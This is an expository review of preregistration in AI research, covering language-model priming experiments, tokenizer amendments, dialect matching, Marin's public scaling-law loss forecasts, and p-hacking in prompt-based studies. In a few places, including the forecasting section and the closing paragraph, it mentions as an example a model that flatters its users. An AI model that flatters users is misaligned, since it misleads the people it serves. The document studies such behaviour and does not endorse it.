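
The requirement of nine cells was less demanding than it sounds, because only three of them had models clearly better than the pilot model. The hypothesis was most likely to fail in those three, since priming might disappear as models improve. Another five cells had models that predicted text less well than the pilot model did. The remaining cell, which had medium models trained for ten passes through the data, nearly repeated the pilot. Its models were the same size as the pilot model and had almost the same perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss), 36.6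 compared with 36.4.

The effect did weaken in those three cells, where naming a noun made it more probable in 98%, 98% and 85% of cases, compared with 99% or 100% in the other six. A cell needed 59 cases out of 100 to pass the registered test, so none came close to failing. The experiment gave useful information about scale, but after the pilot few people would have predicted a different result. The p-values, all below 10⁻¹², overstate the evidence because they were calculated as if the 100 cases were independent, but the cases came from 20 test items and one collection of text.

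The hypothesis about repeated naming was riskier, and it failed under the registered rule. In the largest models with the longest training, priming rose with every repetition in 12 of 25 cases, one short of the required majority. That is still far more than chance would produce, because four unrelated values fall in rising order only one time in 24. Cacioli calls the hypothesis partially confirmed.

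Cacioli suggests that the best models had learned that parents change the subject, so that a fourth "cup" becomes less likely after three. The main support for this explanation is that the effect was strongest in the best models, but that pattern also prompted it. To test the explanation, someone could train new models on transcripts edited to remove changes of subject.

### Failed predictions and a revised theory

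A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether they place the same pictures close together. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of which similarities will reappear whenever someone retrains a network with new random choices. They tested it on networks they trained themselves, and tested related claims on finished models.

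Their table of preregistered predictions has 31 entries, many of which combine several predictions. At least 11 entries include a failed prediction, and about as many held in full. The rest had undecided outcomes, were never tested, or only set rules for classifying a result.

These totals combine easy tests with hard ones. All nine main predictions held in an idealised mathematical model that satisfies the theory's assumptions, but Shi and colleagues point out that this tested their theorem and analysis code, not trained networks. At least five of the six entries for their first two experiments on image networks contain a failure.

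One of these failures concerned the output layer, which multiplies an internal list of numbers *u* by a matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *V*,

output = *W* *u* = (*W* *V*⁻¹)(*V* *u*)

A network with *V* *u* and *W* *V*⁻¹ therefore behaves exactly like one with *u* and *W*, so the task does not determine which version training produces. According to the theory, the random starting values determine this unless training includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that draws every run towards the same version. In a simple linear network without weight decay or a similar restriction, distances did not match in any of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size. With weight decay, they matched reliably once there was enough data.

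For image networks without weight decay, the team predicted that runs would also fail to agree reliably on which ten pictures are nearest to each picture. They decided beforehand to count agreement in at most 69 of 96 pairs as unreliable and agreement in at least 92 as reliable. With 250,000 training pictures, all 96 pairs agreed.

The team lists this prediction among seven errors in its own design. The theorem was about a similarity score that depends on all the distances, and the researchers extended it to nearest neighbours without a proof. The failure therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that a registered prediction can fail to test a theory, even a mathematical one, if researchers derive it incorrectly.

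Shi and colleagues then proved that two versions of a network share a picture's ten nearest neighbours if the gap between the tenth and the eleventh is wide enough. They labelled the result as added after the experiment, registered new predictions from it and trained fresh networks. Those predictions held, but the result guarantees agreement for at most 4.7% of pictures, so it leaves most of the observed agreement unexplained.

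The other failure was more damaging. Contrastive training teaches a network to place two altered copies of a picture close together and other pictures further apart. In the idealised model, two common forms of this training rank all distances in the same order, so a single rising curve converts one network's distances into the other's. The team would consider this falsified for image networks if the best such curve removed less than 20% of the mismatch left by a straight-line conversion. It removed 15%, compared with 100% in a control where the team had applied the theory's curve. In all 64 pairs, the networks differed even in which pictures were nearest neighbours.

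The team kept the proven theorem and stated that these image networks fall outside its assumptions. That is fair, but it means the theorem does not explain what contrastive training did in those networks.

Shi and colleagues similarly tested an explanation of results from finished language models. They had noticed that correcting for chance could erase an apparent tendency of larger models to become more alike, and worked out why only after seeing it in one model family. They then registered predictions for other families. In the Pythia family, they expected the correction to lower the correlation between size and similarity by at least 0.10, but the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. Their explanation had allowed for families in which similarity grows faster than the correction, but they had not foreseen that Pythia would be one of them.

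### Changing the plan as results arrive

Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, studied how to adapt language models to Nepali. Models read text in pieces called tokens. Before dividing text into tokens, the software for Llama-3 and Qwen3 splits Nepali words at every vowel sign. As a result, Qwen3 uses 4.42 times as many tokens for a Nepali text as for its English translation. The usual remedy is to add Nepali tokens, but no token can span a split. Chaudhary repaired the splitting rule and added 32,000 tokens, after which Nepali took about as many tokens as English.

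The main hypothesis was about continued training on Nepali and English text. Chaudhary predicted that the repaired version would use fewer training tokens, and that its prediction error on Nepali would be at most 0.01 bits per byte higher than with either the original tokens or the usual extension. Bits per byte is the loss divided by the amount of text, which allows a fair comparison between models with different tokens.

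The project's repository records how the plan developed over about 38 hours in October 2026.

| Step | Time | What Chaudhary knew | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 4 October, 17:59 | No models trained | Registered hypotheses about why Nepali needs so many tokens |
| New plan | 18:16 | Another team had published that explanation five weeks earlier | Withdrew the first hypotheses and registered the study of existing models |
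| Amendment 1 | 19:50 | No results from trained models | Chose a smaller Qwen model, less data and one seed instead of two; fixed the main analysis |
| Amendment 2 | 21:46 | Llama results for the original tokens and the repair | Added runs with a warm-up phase and the verdict "worse" |
| Amendment 3 | 5 October, 03:24 | All main and warm-up results | Planned to retrain the Llama models with a marker at the start of each document |
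| Amendment 4 | 16:08 | All earlier results | Planned to train the repaired version for as many steps as the usual extension |
| Amendments 5–7 | 6 October, 00:48–07:30 | All earlier results | Added seeds and a higher learning rate |

The main hypothesis failed. Models with the original tokens predicted Nepali best, and the repaired version was worse by 0.038 bits per byte on Llama and 0.070 on Qwen. It was also worse than the usual extension, by 0.026 on Llama and 0.009 on Qwen.

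After seeing results, Chaudhary added a verdict for a clear loss. The earlier plan allowed only "better", "non-inferior" and "no detectable difference". The addition made the rules less favourable to the main hypothesis, which makes the late change less suspicious.

Retraining the Llama models also counted against the repaired version. The registered scoring method put a start marker before each text, but these models had never seen the marker in training. Scored this way, the repaired version trailed the usual extension by only 0.006 and passed as non-inferior. After retraining with the marker, the gap was 0.026. If Chaudhary had followed the registered plan exactly, the Llama comparison with the usual extension would have been a false success.

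The commit history cannot show what happened between commits. Chaudhary controls the repository and acknowledges that it provides no outside time stamp. Readers also have to trust the statement that bugs halted some early runs before they produced results. Everything up to the Llama retraining took about 11 hours, so the dates are weak evidence here. Chaudhary registered one of the dated hypotheses after measuring how many tokens the repair saved, and therefore reports that result as a measurement rather than a prediction.

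A complete record of decisions also doesn't make up for too few seeds. On Qwen, the first comparison between the repair and the usual extension gave a gap of 0.0094, with a 95% interval of 0.0084 to 0.0104 that accounted only for variation in the choice of test documents. Chaudhary predicted that a second seed would change the gap by less than 0.005, but it changed by 0.0057, more than half its original size.

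Shi and colleagues' records have some of the same limits. The team lists 12 deviations, one of which is that they edited a script after it had produced output and did not log the change. An independent script reproduced the numbers. The evidence that one set of predictions came before the scores is the creation times of files on the team's own computer. Ten of the frozen files are not yet public.

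### Predictions that could tell explanations apart

Chat models tend to answer in standard English whatever dialect the user writes in. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) asked which stage of training causes this. They compared checkpoints from ten open model families and retrained one small model. They froze their plan on 1 October 2026, before the main runs, and released it with a log of deviations.

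The researchers expected models to match prestigious features of a user's English, such as British spelling, more than stigmatised ones, such as the grammar of African American English. They predicted that this gap would grow most during preference training. They also wrote down what they would conclude if they were wrong: the gap might come from imitating example answers in the stage before, it might build up across all stages, or training might push all informal English towards the standard.

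In OLMo-2-7B, the gap shrank from 0.230 after pre-training to 0.141 after imitation and 0.087 after preference training. It shrank in all ten families. These results best fit the idea that training standardises all informal English, with the larger change during imitation. The team had named this alternative beforehand, so the results that contradicted their prediction were also evidence for the alternative.

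Another experiment tested two explanations for why models might match a user's variety of English. If models match users automatically, they should match every variety, but if they imitate the way people seek approval, they should mainly match the prestigious ones. The team predicted that trained models would match informal standard English more than stigmatised dialects. After preference training, OLMo-2-7B hardly matched either (0.009 and 0.001 on a scale where 1 is a full match), and the difference was too small to distinguish the two explanations.

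Kou and colleagues also tested whether preference data could cause the behaviour. They repeated preference training on a small model, adding pairs in which the preferred answer used the user's dialect, and predicted that dialect in the model's answers would rise steadily with the number of pairs. They saw no effect at the registered amounts, which went up to 20,000 pairs. They then tried 60,000 pairs, a third of the training data, which was not in the plan. The match with the user's dialect rose by an average of 0.043 over four training runs, with individual runs ranging from 0.023 to 0.090. Preference data can therefore produce the behaviour, but the predicted steady rise did not appear.

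As its main finding, the paper reports that preference training favours matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. The deviation log shows that this result comes from a statistical test the team added after registration. The registered test's estimates were in the same direction in nine families, but the interval excluded zero in only two. The added test may well be better, because it compares different versions of the same request. Since the team chose it later, the finding still needs confirmation on new models.

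In one case, the plan helped prevent a false finding. A simple formality score suggested that models answered dialect speakers more formally in 9 of 24 comparisons after imitation training. The score failed a check against human judgements, and the measure named in the plan showed the difference in only 2 of 24.

Finally, the team designed a new set of preference pairs to make models match a user's dialect without exaggerating it, and fixed five criteria before seeing results. The small model met two of them. Its match on dialect features absent from the new pairs rose by 0.173, and it followed instructions as well as before. It failed the other three because it did not match the user's level of dialect closely enough, did not adjust when that level changed, and still used some dialect when asked for standard English.

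Cacioli did not preregister a test of why training produced priming. He proposes that it happens because parents repeat themselves. When one of the nine test nouns appears in the transcripts, it has a 36% chance of appearing again within three sentences. Only 524 of nearly 894,000 sentences contain two or more of the nouns, so the models rarely saw objects contrasted. But no experiment changed the amount of repetition, and in an exploratory check, nouns that parents repeated more often did not show stronger priming. With only nine nouns, that check could easily have missed a relationship. Cacioli also suggests that mutual exclusivity requires images or other referents, but notes that this rests on comparing separate studies.

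Chaudhary's original hypothesis was also only about whether the repair would work. The amendments tested possible reasons for its failure. Because the repaired version needs fewer tokens, it had taken 26% fewer training steps than the usual extension. When Chaudhary trained it for the same number of steps, it beat the usual extension on Qwen by 0.010 bits per byte but was still worse on Llama by 0.012, about half the earlier gap. Shorter training therefore seems to account for the whole deficit on Qwen and about half of it on Llama, although the extra steps reused 35% of the data.

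The learning rate was another possible reason. Chaudhary predicted that a higher rate would improve the Qwen model with the original tokens by less than 0.005, which would let the repaired version catch up. The original-token model improved by 0.021 and stayed 0.024 ahead of the repaired version.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment on the output layer most directly separated two possible causes of differences between runs, which were random starting values and momentum, a common technique that carries part of each training step over into the next. The team trained some output layers without momentum, in a way that preserves the starting imbalance. It predicted that momentum would create a larger imbalance even when the layer started balanced or nearly so, and the prediction held in all eight tests. Starting values mattered too, but without momentum their contribution to the disagreement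 about distances was only about a fifth as large as the total imbalance effect with momentum. The team could make such comparisons because its networks were small. The experiment's 4,352 training runs, almost half of them pilots, took about 21 hours on a single graphics processor.

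## How well can the outcome of a large training run be forecast?

Shi and colleagues could train thousands of small networks to test their predictions, but the developers of a large language model often get only one attempt, which occupies hundreds of chips for months. They therefore try to predict the model's final loss from runs that use much less compute. The best of these forecasts have come within 1% of the actual loss.

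### Extending a curve

The simplest scaling law relates a run's final loss to the amount of computation it uses:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and L(C) is the final loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. The other term, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.1, doubling the compute removes about 7% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

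A team can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The team therefore picks several small compute budgets, trains models of different sizes at each one, and finds the lowest loss for each budget. It then fits E, A and α to those losses.

Suppose the fit gives E = 1.8, and the best model at the largest of these budgets has a loss of 2.7, of which 0.9 is reducible. The forecast for a run with 300 times as much compute is

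1.8 + 0.9 × 300^(−α)

The forecast is about 2.309 if α is 0.100 and 2.323 if α is 0.095, so a 5% error in the exponent changes it by only 0.6%.

Such small percentage errors are less impressive than they look, because most of the loss is E, which no amount of compute can remove. In this example, lowering the final loss by 0.2% would take about 10% more compute, and lowering it by 1% would take about 60% more, so a 1% forecast error is about as large as the effect of a large change in compute. Still, a forecast this close can rule out some other formulas. A formula without E that has the same level and slope at the largest fitted run would predict 2.23, more than 3% lower.

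OpenAI made this kind of forecast widely known with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted the same formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. It did this shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value. However, OpenAI published the forecast only together with the result, so outsiders had to trust the company about when it made the forecast and whether it had made others.

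### Marin's public forecasts

Marin, an open AI lab, announces its experiments in public issues. Before a large run, the team posts a forecast of the loss, and anyone can watch the loss live as the model trains. Marin also publishes failures in *Selected Experiment Reports*, a staff-curated list that includes several attempts to improve a model with reformatted web pages that brought no major improvement over a control.

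Marin's Delphi project is a set of models built to fit and test a scaling law, with training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Marin registered a forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, and the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss. The fits behind it used 300 times less compute than the run. Marin held out the runs at 10²¹ operations and above, so the fitted budgets covered about a hundredfold range, and the forecast extrapolated over a wider range than that.

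In spring 2026 the lab applied the method to a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The model has 129 billion parameters but uses 16 billion per token. Percy Liang, who created Marin with David Hall, announced the registered prediction, a loss of 2.252. The final loss was lower, according to the summary published with Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that it was within 1% of the prediction. Together, these reports put the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

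| Marin run | Parameters (used per token) | Tokens | Operations | Public issue | Final loss against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion (all) | 600 billion | 10²³ | – | Within 0.2% |
| First large mixture of experts | 129 billion (16 billion) | 1 trillion | About 10²³ | 4697 | Within 1%, on the low side |
| Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | About 1.2 × 10²³ | 6044 | Within 1% |
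| 2026 flagship | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8435 | Training recipe changed during the run |

A loss lower than forecast means the model predicts text better than the team expected, but it is still a forecasting error, just as a higher loss would be. A team praised for beating its forecasts can make sure it does so by registering cautious ones. The better measure of a forecast is therefore its distance from the result in either direction.

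The forecast for the flagship run is harder to judge. The team used runs 300 times smaller to predict the model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, called the forecast "a lower bound on performance" in its announcement, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), because the team would keep improving the model during the run. Only a worse result than forecast would therefore count against the prediction.

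The team made changes during the run, which finished on 5 November 2026. The loss curve in Dial (2026), *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, marks an update to the data mixture, a second phase of the mixture, and two increases in how much text the model reads at once. If a run like this ends with a loss below its forecast, the scaling law may have been too pessimistic or the changes may have helped. A team could tell these explanations apart by leaving the original forecast unchanged and posting a prediction for each change before making it.

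Changes to the training data make forecasting harder. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) call scaling laws reliable for a single data distribution, but note that less is known about how the predictions should change with the data. For example, Snowball's training mixture contained more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text, so Dial warns against comparing Snowball's loss directly with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

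### Choosing runs that can be forecast

Marin's good forecasting record partly reflects which runs it chose to carry out. Dial writes that registering a forecast "only means something" if the team works hard on the forecast and picks a design it trusts to scale predictably. Both earlier mixture-of-experts runs had trained without sudden jumps in loss, so a flagship design that differed greatly from theirs needed a larger advantage to justify the risk.

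Small changes in training settings can have large effects. In one test, the team raised the learning rate for the model's embedding, the layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers. At the original rate, the largest spike in that layer's gradient was about 6 times the median. It grew to about 60 times the median when the rate was 20% higher, and about 700 times when it was 40% higher. A separate fault in the final layer affected roughly one run in ten, and only one step in 10,000 within those runs. A scaling law fitted to small runs that trained normally does not predict faults like these.

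The team also has to extrapolate the training settings. For the flagship, it used a formula in which the learning rate falls as the model gets wider or is trained on more text. All else equal, training on ten times as many tokens lowers the learning rate by about 55%. If this formula stops working at large scale, the loss forecast fails too, even if the scaling law would have held under the right settings.

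Marin's own earlier runs lacked this preparation, and scaling laws could not have predicted their outcomes because the team was still making decisions during training. Hall recalls that the team improvised the hyperparameters for a 32-billion-parameter model, and that the run had loss spikes until the team changed the architecture partway through. Marin acknowledges that the phases of an earlier run, for an 8-billion-parameter model, "were not planned in advance". The team added better data, then returned to a high learning rate when it found it had more time, and cooled the model down again when time ran short.

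### How wide should the margin of error be?

A forecast is more informative with an interval, such as a range that should contain the result 95% of the time. The share of such intervals that contain the result is their coverage. Teams usually calculate an interval by measuring how far the small runs scatter around the fitted curve, then working out how much the curve could shift. These intervals tend to be too narrow when the target run is much larger than the small runs, because the calculation includes only some of the ways the forecast could be wrong.

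One reason is that E, A and α can compensate for one another. The table compares the curve from the first example with one that has lower values of E and α.

| Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | E = 1.8, α = 0.100 | E = 1.7, α = 0.0918 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 3.226 | 3.225 |
| 1/10 | 2.933 | 2.934 |
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.699 |
| 300 | 2.309 | 2.292 |

The curves differ by at most 0.002 across the fitted range, so a little random variation between runs could hide which is right. At 300 times the compute, they differ by 0.017. A careful interval accounts for this uncertainty, but a team that treats one value of E as known leaves most of it out.

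The formula could also be wrong. It fails at the low end, where the predicted loss grows without limit as compute approaches zero. A model that had learned nothing and gave each of Delphi's 128,256 tokens the same probability would have a loss of only 11.8. Developers don't plan runs that small, but the loss may also depart from the formula at the high end, perhaps because they run out of new text and have to repeat it. The calculated interval would not account for that error. If the real errors are spread twice as widely as the calculation implies, a 95% interval will contain the result only about 67% of the time.

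A few successful forecasts don't show how reliable a method is. Prediction intervals that contain the true result only 67% of the time would still contain four results out of four about one time in five. A better check is to forecast finished runs as if their outcomes were unknown, then measure the errors. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does this for loss on mathematical text. It fits curves to the first part of each completed run, predicts where the run will end, and reports the average and worst errors. This is easier than forecasting a run 300 times larger than any before it, because the early part of a run already reflects its data and settings. The equivalent check for a scaling law is to fit it to only the smallest runs and predict the larger ones, with as large a gap in scale as in the real forecast.

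### From loss to benchmark scores

Most people want to know whether a model will answer questions correctly or write working programs, not what its loss will be. Scores on such tasks can stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly while the loss falls smoothly. For example, suppose a 20-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right about 1% of the time. At 90% per token it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time.

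Delphi's forecasts of benchmark scores therefore have two steps. In the first, the team predicts a smooth quantity, such as the loss on the correct answer. In the second, it converts this to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = g + (h − g) / (1 + e^(k(s − s₀)))

Here *s* is the loss on the correct answer, *g* is the accuracy of guessing, and *h* is the highest accuracy the curve allows. The curve is steepest at *s*₀, and *k* sets how steep it is. For a test with four options, take *g* = 25%, *h* = 100%, *k* = 10 and *s*₀ = 1. As the loss falls from 1.5 to 1.25, accuracy rises from 25.5% to 31%. An equal further fall, to 1, raises accuracy to 62.5%. An error of 0.05 in the first step therefore changes the predicted accuracy by less than half a point near a loss of 1.5, but by about 9 points near a loss of 1.

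Below about 10²¹ operations, Delphi's models score near chance on the final tests even as the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve, so they are of little use for fitting the second curve. Marin therefore fits that curve to models from outside the project. This assumes that models trained on different data have the same accuracy when they have the same loss on correct answers, which may not hold if some of them were trained on questions similar to those in the tests.

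Forecasts of large training runs have been accurate for some tasks and not for others. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), researchers used a series of small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took 1% of the compute used for the larger ones. The predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks, but the average error on four harder tasks was 6.9 points. An error that large could easily exceed the improvement a developer hopes to see.

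Average loss also discards information that a forecaster could use. If a model gets better at predicting half of the tokens and equally worse at the other half, its average loss stays the same, but its score on a particular test may change a lot. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that forecasts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its forecasts were more accurate than those from S-shaped curves based on average loss. But the network offers even less of an explanation than a formula with three adjustable numbers.

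OpenAI had already found limits to such forecasts with GPT-4. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, it predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. The other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

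OpenAI also reported that a trend reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. A model reads about someone who took a bet and has to judge whether the bet was wise, given the odds. In the worked examples in the prompt, wise bets always paid off and foolish ones lost. In the test question, either a wise bet lost or a foolish one paid off. Larger models had increasingly judged the bet by its outcome, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than smaller models. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models.

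Most forecasts of loss also stop at the end of pre-training, before developers turn the base model into an assistant. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) compares pre-training to a marathon and the later stages to a hedge maze. Marin produced more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and the released version descends from a network of 14 models. Most of those 14 got worse on at least some benchmarks, even though each generation was better overall. Feuer calls the science of comparing benchmark scores at equal compute immature and says Marin presents such comparisons mainly to improve its score forecasts.

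### Forecasting loss without explaining behaviour

A scaling law can forecast loss accurately without predicting which behaviours training will produce. Suppose that flattery affects only one in every 10,000 tokens of the test text, and that a change in training alters the loss on those tokens by 1, a very large amount. The average loss then changes by only 0.0001. Marin allows for an error of 0.2% in its best forecast, which at a loss of 2.3 is about 46 times larger than that change, so a model that flatters and one that doesn't could both match the forecast.

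A narrow forecast that comes true supports the claim that this recipe keeps improving at the same rate on this kind of data. It does not favour any of the three explanations of flattery if they all imply the same pre-training loss.

Accurate loss forecasts are indirectly useful for studying behaviour. If a run's loss departs from the forecast early on, the team can look for a bug before the model is finished. This matters because a strange behaviour may come from a fault in the run instead of the cause the researchers had in mind.

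Researchers could also extend a curve of flattery rates from small models, although Hindsight Neglect shows how such a curve can mislead. To test an explanation, they would need to forecast a difference between two versions of the large model. For example, the company with the flattering model could train some small models on its control ratings and others on its flattery-neutral ratings, extend both curves, and register the difference in flattery rates it expects at full size. Both large versions could start from the same base model, so the company would not have to repeat the expensive pre-training.

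## What does preregistration add when the model already exists?

Most researchers who study how AI models behave do not train them. They send prompts to a finished model and score its answers, and they can begin as soon as a company releases it. They could therefore run the whole test a few hours before registering it, whereas a team that trains a model can register the training run before the model exists.

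### Many choices at little cost

Michelle Vaccaro compares three kinds of research in the position paper *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Psychologists have many choices when they design an experiment, but trying another version means recruiting and paying more people. Machine learning researchers can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but everyone uses the same questions and the same score. Researchers who run behavioural experiments on language models have at least as many choices as psychologists and can try each new version in seconds for pennies, but readers see only the version they publish.

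The paper lists 31 ways to exploit this freedom. A researcher can switch to another version of the model, or change its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. They can also reorder the instructions in the prompt, let an agent remember earlier trials, retry when the model refuses to answer, or change how a grading model scores the answers.

To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people usually score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ran from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different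 companies and reported that all three share the human bias. The range somewhat exaggerates the problem, because each question counts as a separate experiment, whereas most researchers would average over the five.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the risk of wrong conclusions in studies that use models to label text. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with 18 models on 37 labelling tasks. By choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the false hypotheses and hidden 98.1% of the true effects. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so a plan that fixes only the prompt would do little to reduce it.

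### What Vaccaro would register

Vaccaro wants researchers to register the exact version of the model, and the date they used it if they reach it through a company's servers, because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. The plan should contain every prompt word for word, the settings, the grading model and its instructions, and a rule for refusals and unreadable answers. Researchers who want to claim that a result holds across models or prompts have to list those models or prompts beforehand and report the results for every one.

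The plan must also describe the pilot work, including how many prompts the researchers tried and on which models. They may let a pilot determine later steps if they write down the rule first. For example, they could commit to using harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right in the pilot. They also confirm that they have not started collecting data.

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worthwhile here. They wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to keep trying versions of an experiment until one works. Others argue that AI researchers already share their code, so anyone can check a result. Vaccaro answers that the code reproduces only the published version, and that reviewers rarely have time to try other versions.

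Readers who can test a finding on their own prompts don't need to trust the original researcher's plan. But they need new prompts, because the published one will probably give the same result on the same model.

Vaccaro answers several other objections. Researchers can register a whole set of setups and a rule for combining the results, so that the conclusion doesn't rest on a single arbitrary setup. They can register estimates or prediction scores instead of significance tests, and they can still report surprises as exploratory.

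As with training runs, a researcher could still try several experiments first and then preregister the one that worked. Having to describe the pilot work may deter some people from doing this, but outsiders can't check the description.

### Waiting for a model that nobody has used

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Their protocol has four steps:

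1. Finish the procedure on today's models, trying as many prompts and settings as you like.
2. Register the final procedure, together with rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first one.

Researchers can't have fitted a prompt to a model that wasn't available when they wrote the prompt. People who work for AI companies or test models for them are an exception, because they can often use a model before its release.

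The eligibility rules must be clear enough that a stranger could apply them. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of invalid answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family or drops an old one. Without such rules, a researcher who disliked the result could declare the model unsuitable and wait for another.

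The team tried the protocol on two tasks where a dishonest researcher would want a false result. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was presumably always "person". In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The dishonest researcher would want the second day to come out lower, to show that a diet works, but it was actually lower in only about half the pairs.

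The team wrote 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings. Some contained hints, such as a remark that polished wording may be a sign of AI. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

The team registered the plan on 25 March 2026, after testing existing models. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. The newest model before the registration was OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

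| Comparison | Hacks on the earlier model | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, GPT 5.4 to Grok 4.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Food diaries, GPT 5.4 to Grok 4.20 | 6 | 5 |
| Peer reviews, all 20 models in order of release | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all 20 models in order of release | 44 | 32 (73%) |

In the paper's full results table, six of the seven hacks failed. GPT 5.4 was not among the pilot models named in the registration because it had just come out, but starting from it did not make the result look better. If the team had started from the next most recent model, GPT 5.3, all five of its hacks would have failed on Grok 4.20.

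However, the differences were tiny. The peer-review hack failed because the number of reviews attributed to AI fell from four to two. In the five diary hacks that failed, the share fell from 53–56% on GPT 5.4 to 46–52% on Grok 4.20. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. If every diary hack had been a lucky fluctuation, about 69% would have failed on the next model, which is close to the 73% the team observed.

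A result has to reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level. Only two diary results in the study reached that, both from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thomas and colleagues chose a lower threshold to detect shifts of about three points, but 100 pairs are too few to distinguish a shift that small from chance.

The peer reviews provide better evidence that some false results are specific to one model. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ten reviews at a time, it attributed 11–13% of them to AI, depending on the settings. With the same settings, the next models to give valid answers attributed none of the reviews to AI.

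Hacking was also possible on Grok 4.20. Four of the 15 configurations that had failed to produce the wanted result on GPT 5.4 produced it on Grok 4.20, compared with one of the seven that had succeeded. Success on the old model therefore didn't help in choosing a configuration for the new one, which is how the protocol should work. But waiting for a newer model doesn't replace registering, because four of the six models released after the registration produced the wanted result with at least one configuration.

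A dishonest researcher could secretly register a separate plan for each of the 11 diary configurations and reveal only the plans for the three that worked on Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues note that the AsPredicted registry blocks near-duplicate plans, but a dishonest researcher could avoid this by using several registries or accounts.

The team used the same 11 configurations on every model, so the study also didn't test the most determined kind of p-hacking, in which a researcher might rewrite a prompt dozens of times to suit one model. Such a prompt might fail more often on the next model because it exploits the first model's quirks, or less often because its hints are so strong that any model would follow them.

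For someone who registered on a random day during the study period, the median wait for the next eligible release was about ten days.

### When a real effect disappears

If a result fails to replicate on the next model, it may have been an artefact of the prompt, or the new model may behave differently. This ambiguity matters less when the model is only a measuring instrument. For example, if people ate less on the second day of a food diary, any competent model should detect the difference. Thomas and colleagues checked this by resampling the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected the effect about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did.

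Researchers who study the models themselves have a bigger problem, because a correct finding about one model may not hold for the next. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave the same prompts to models from four years of releases. Whether a model kept its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that built it. Some coding agents also behaved differently in different software. A study may correctly find that a model flatters its users, for example, but its successor may not, perhaps because the company noticed and fixed the problem.

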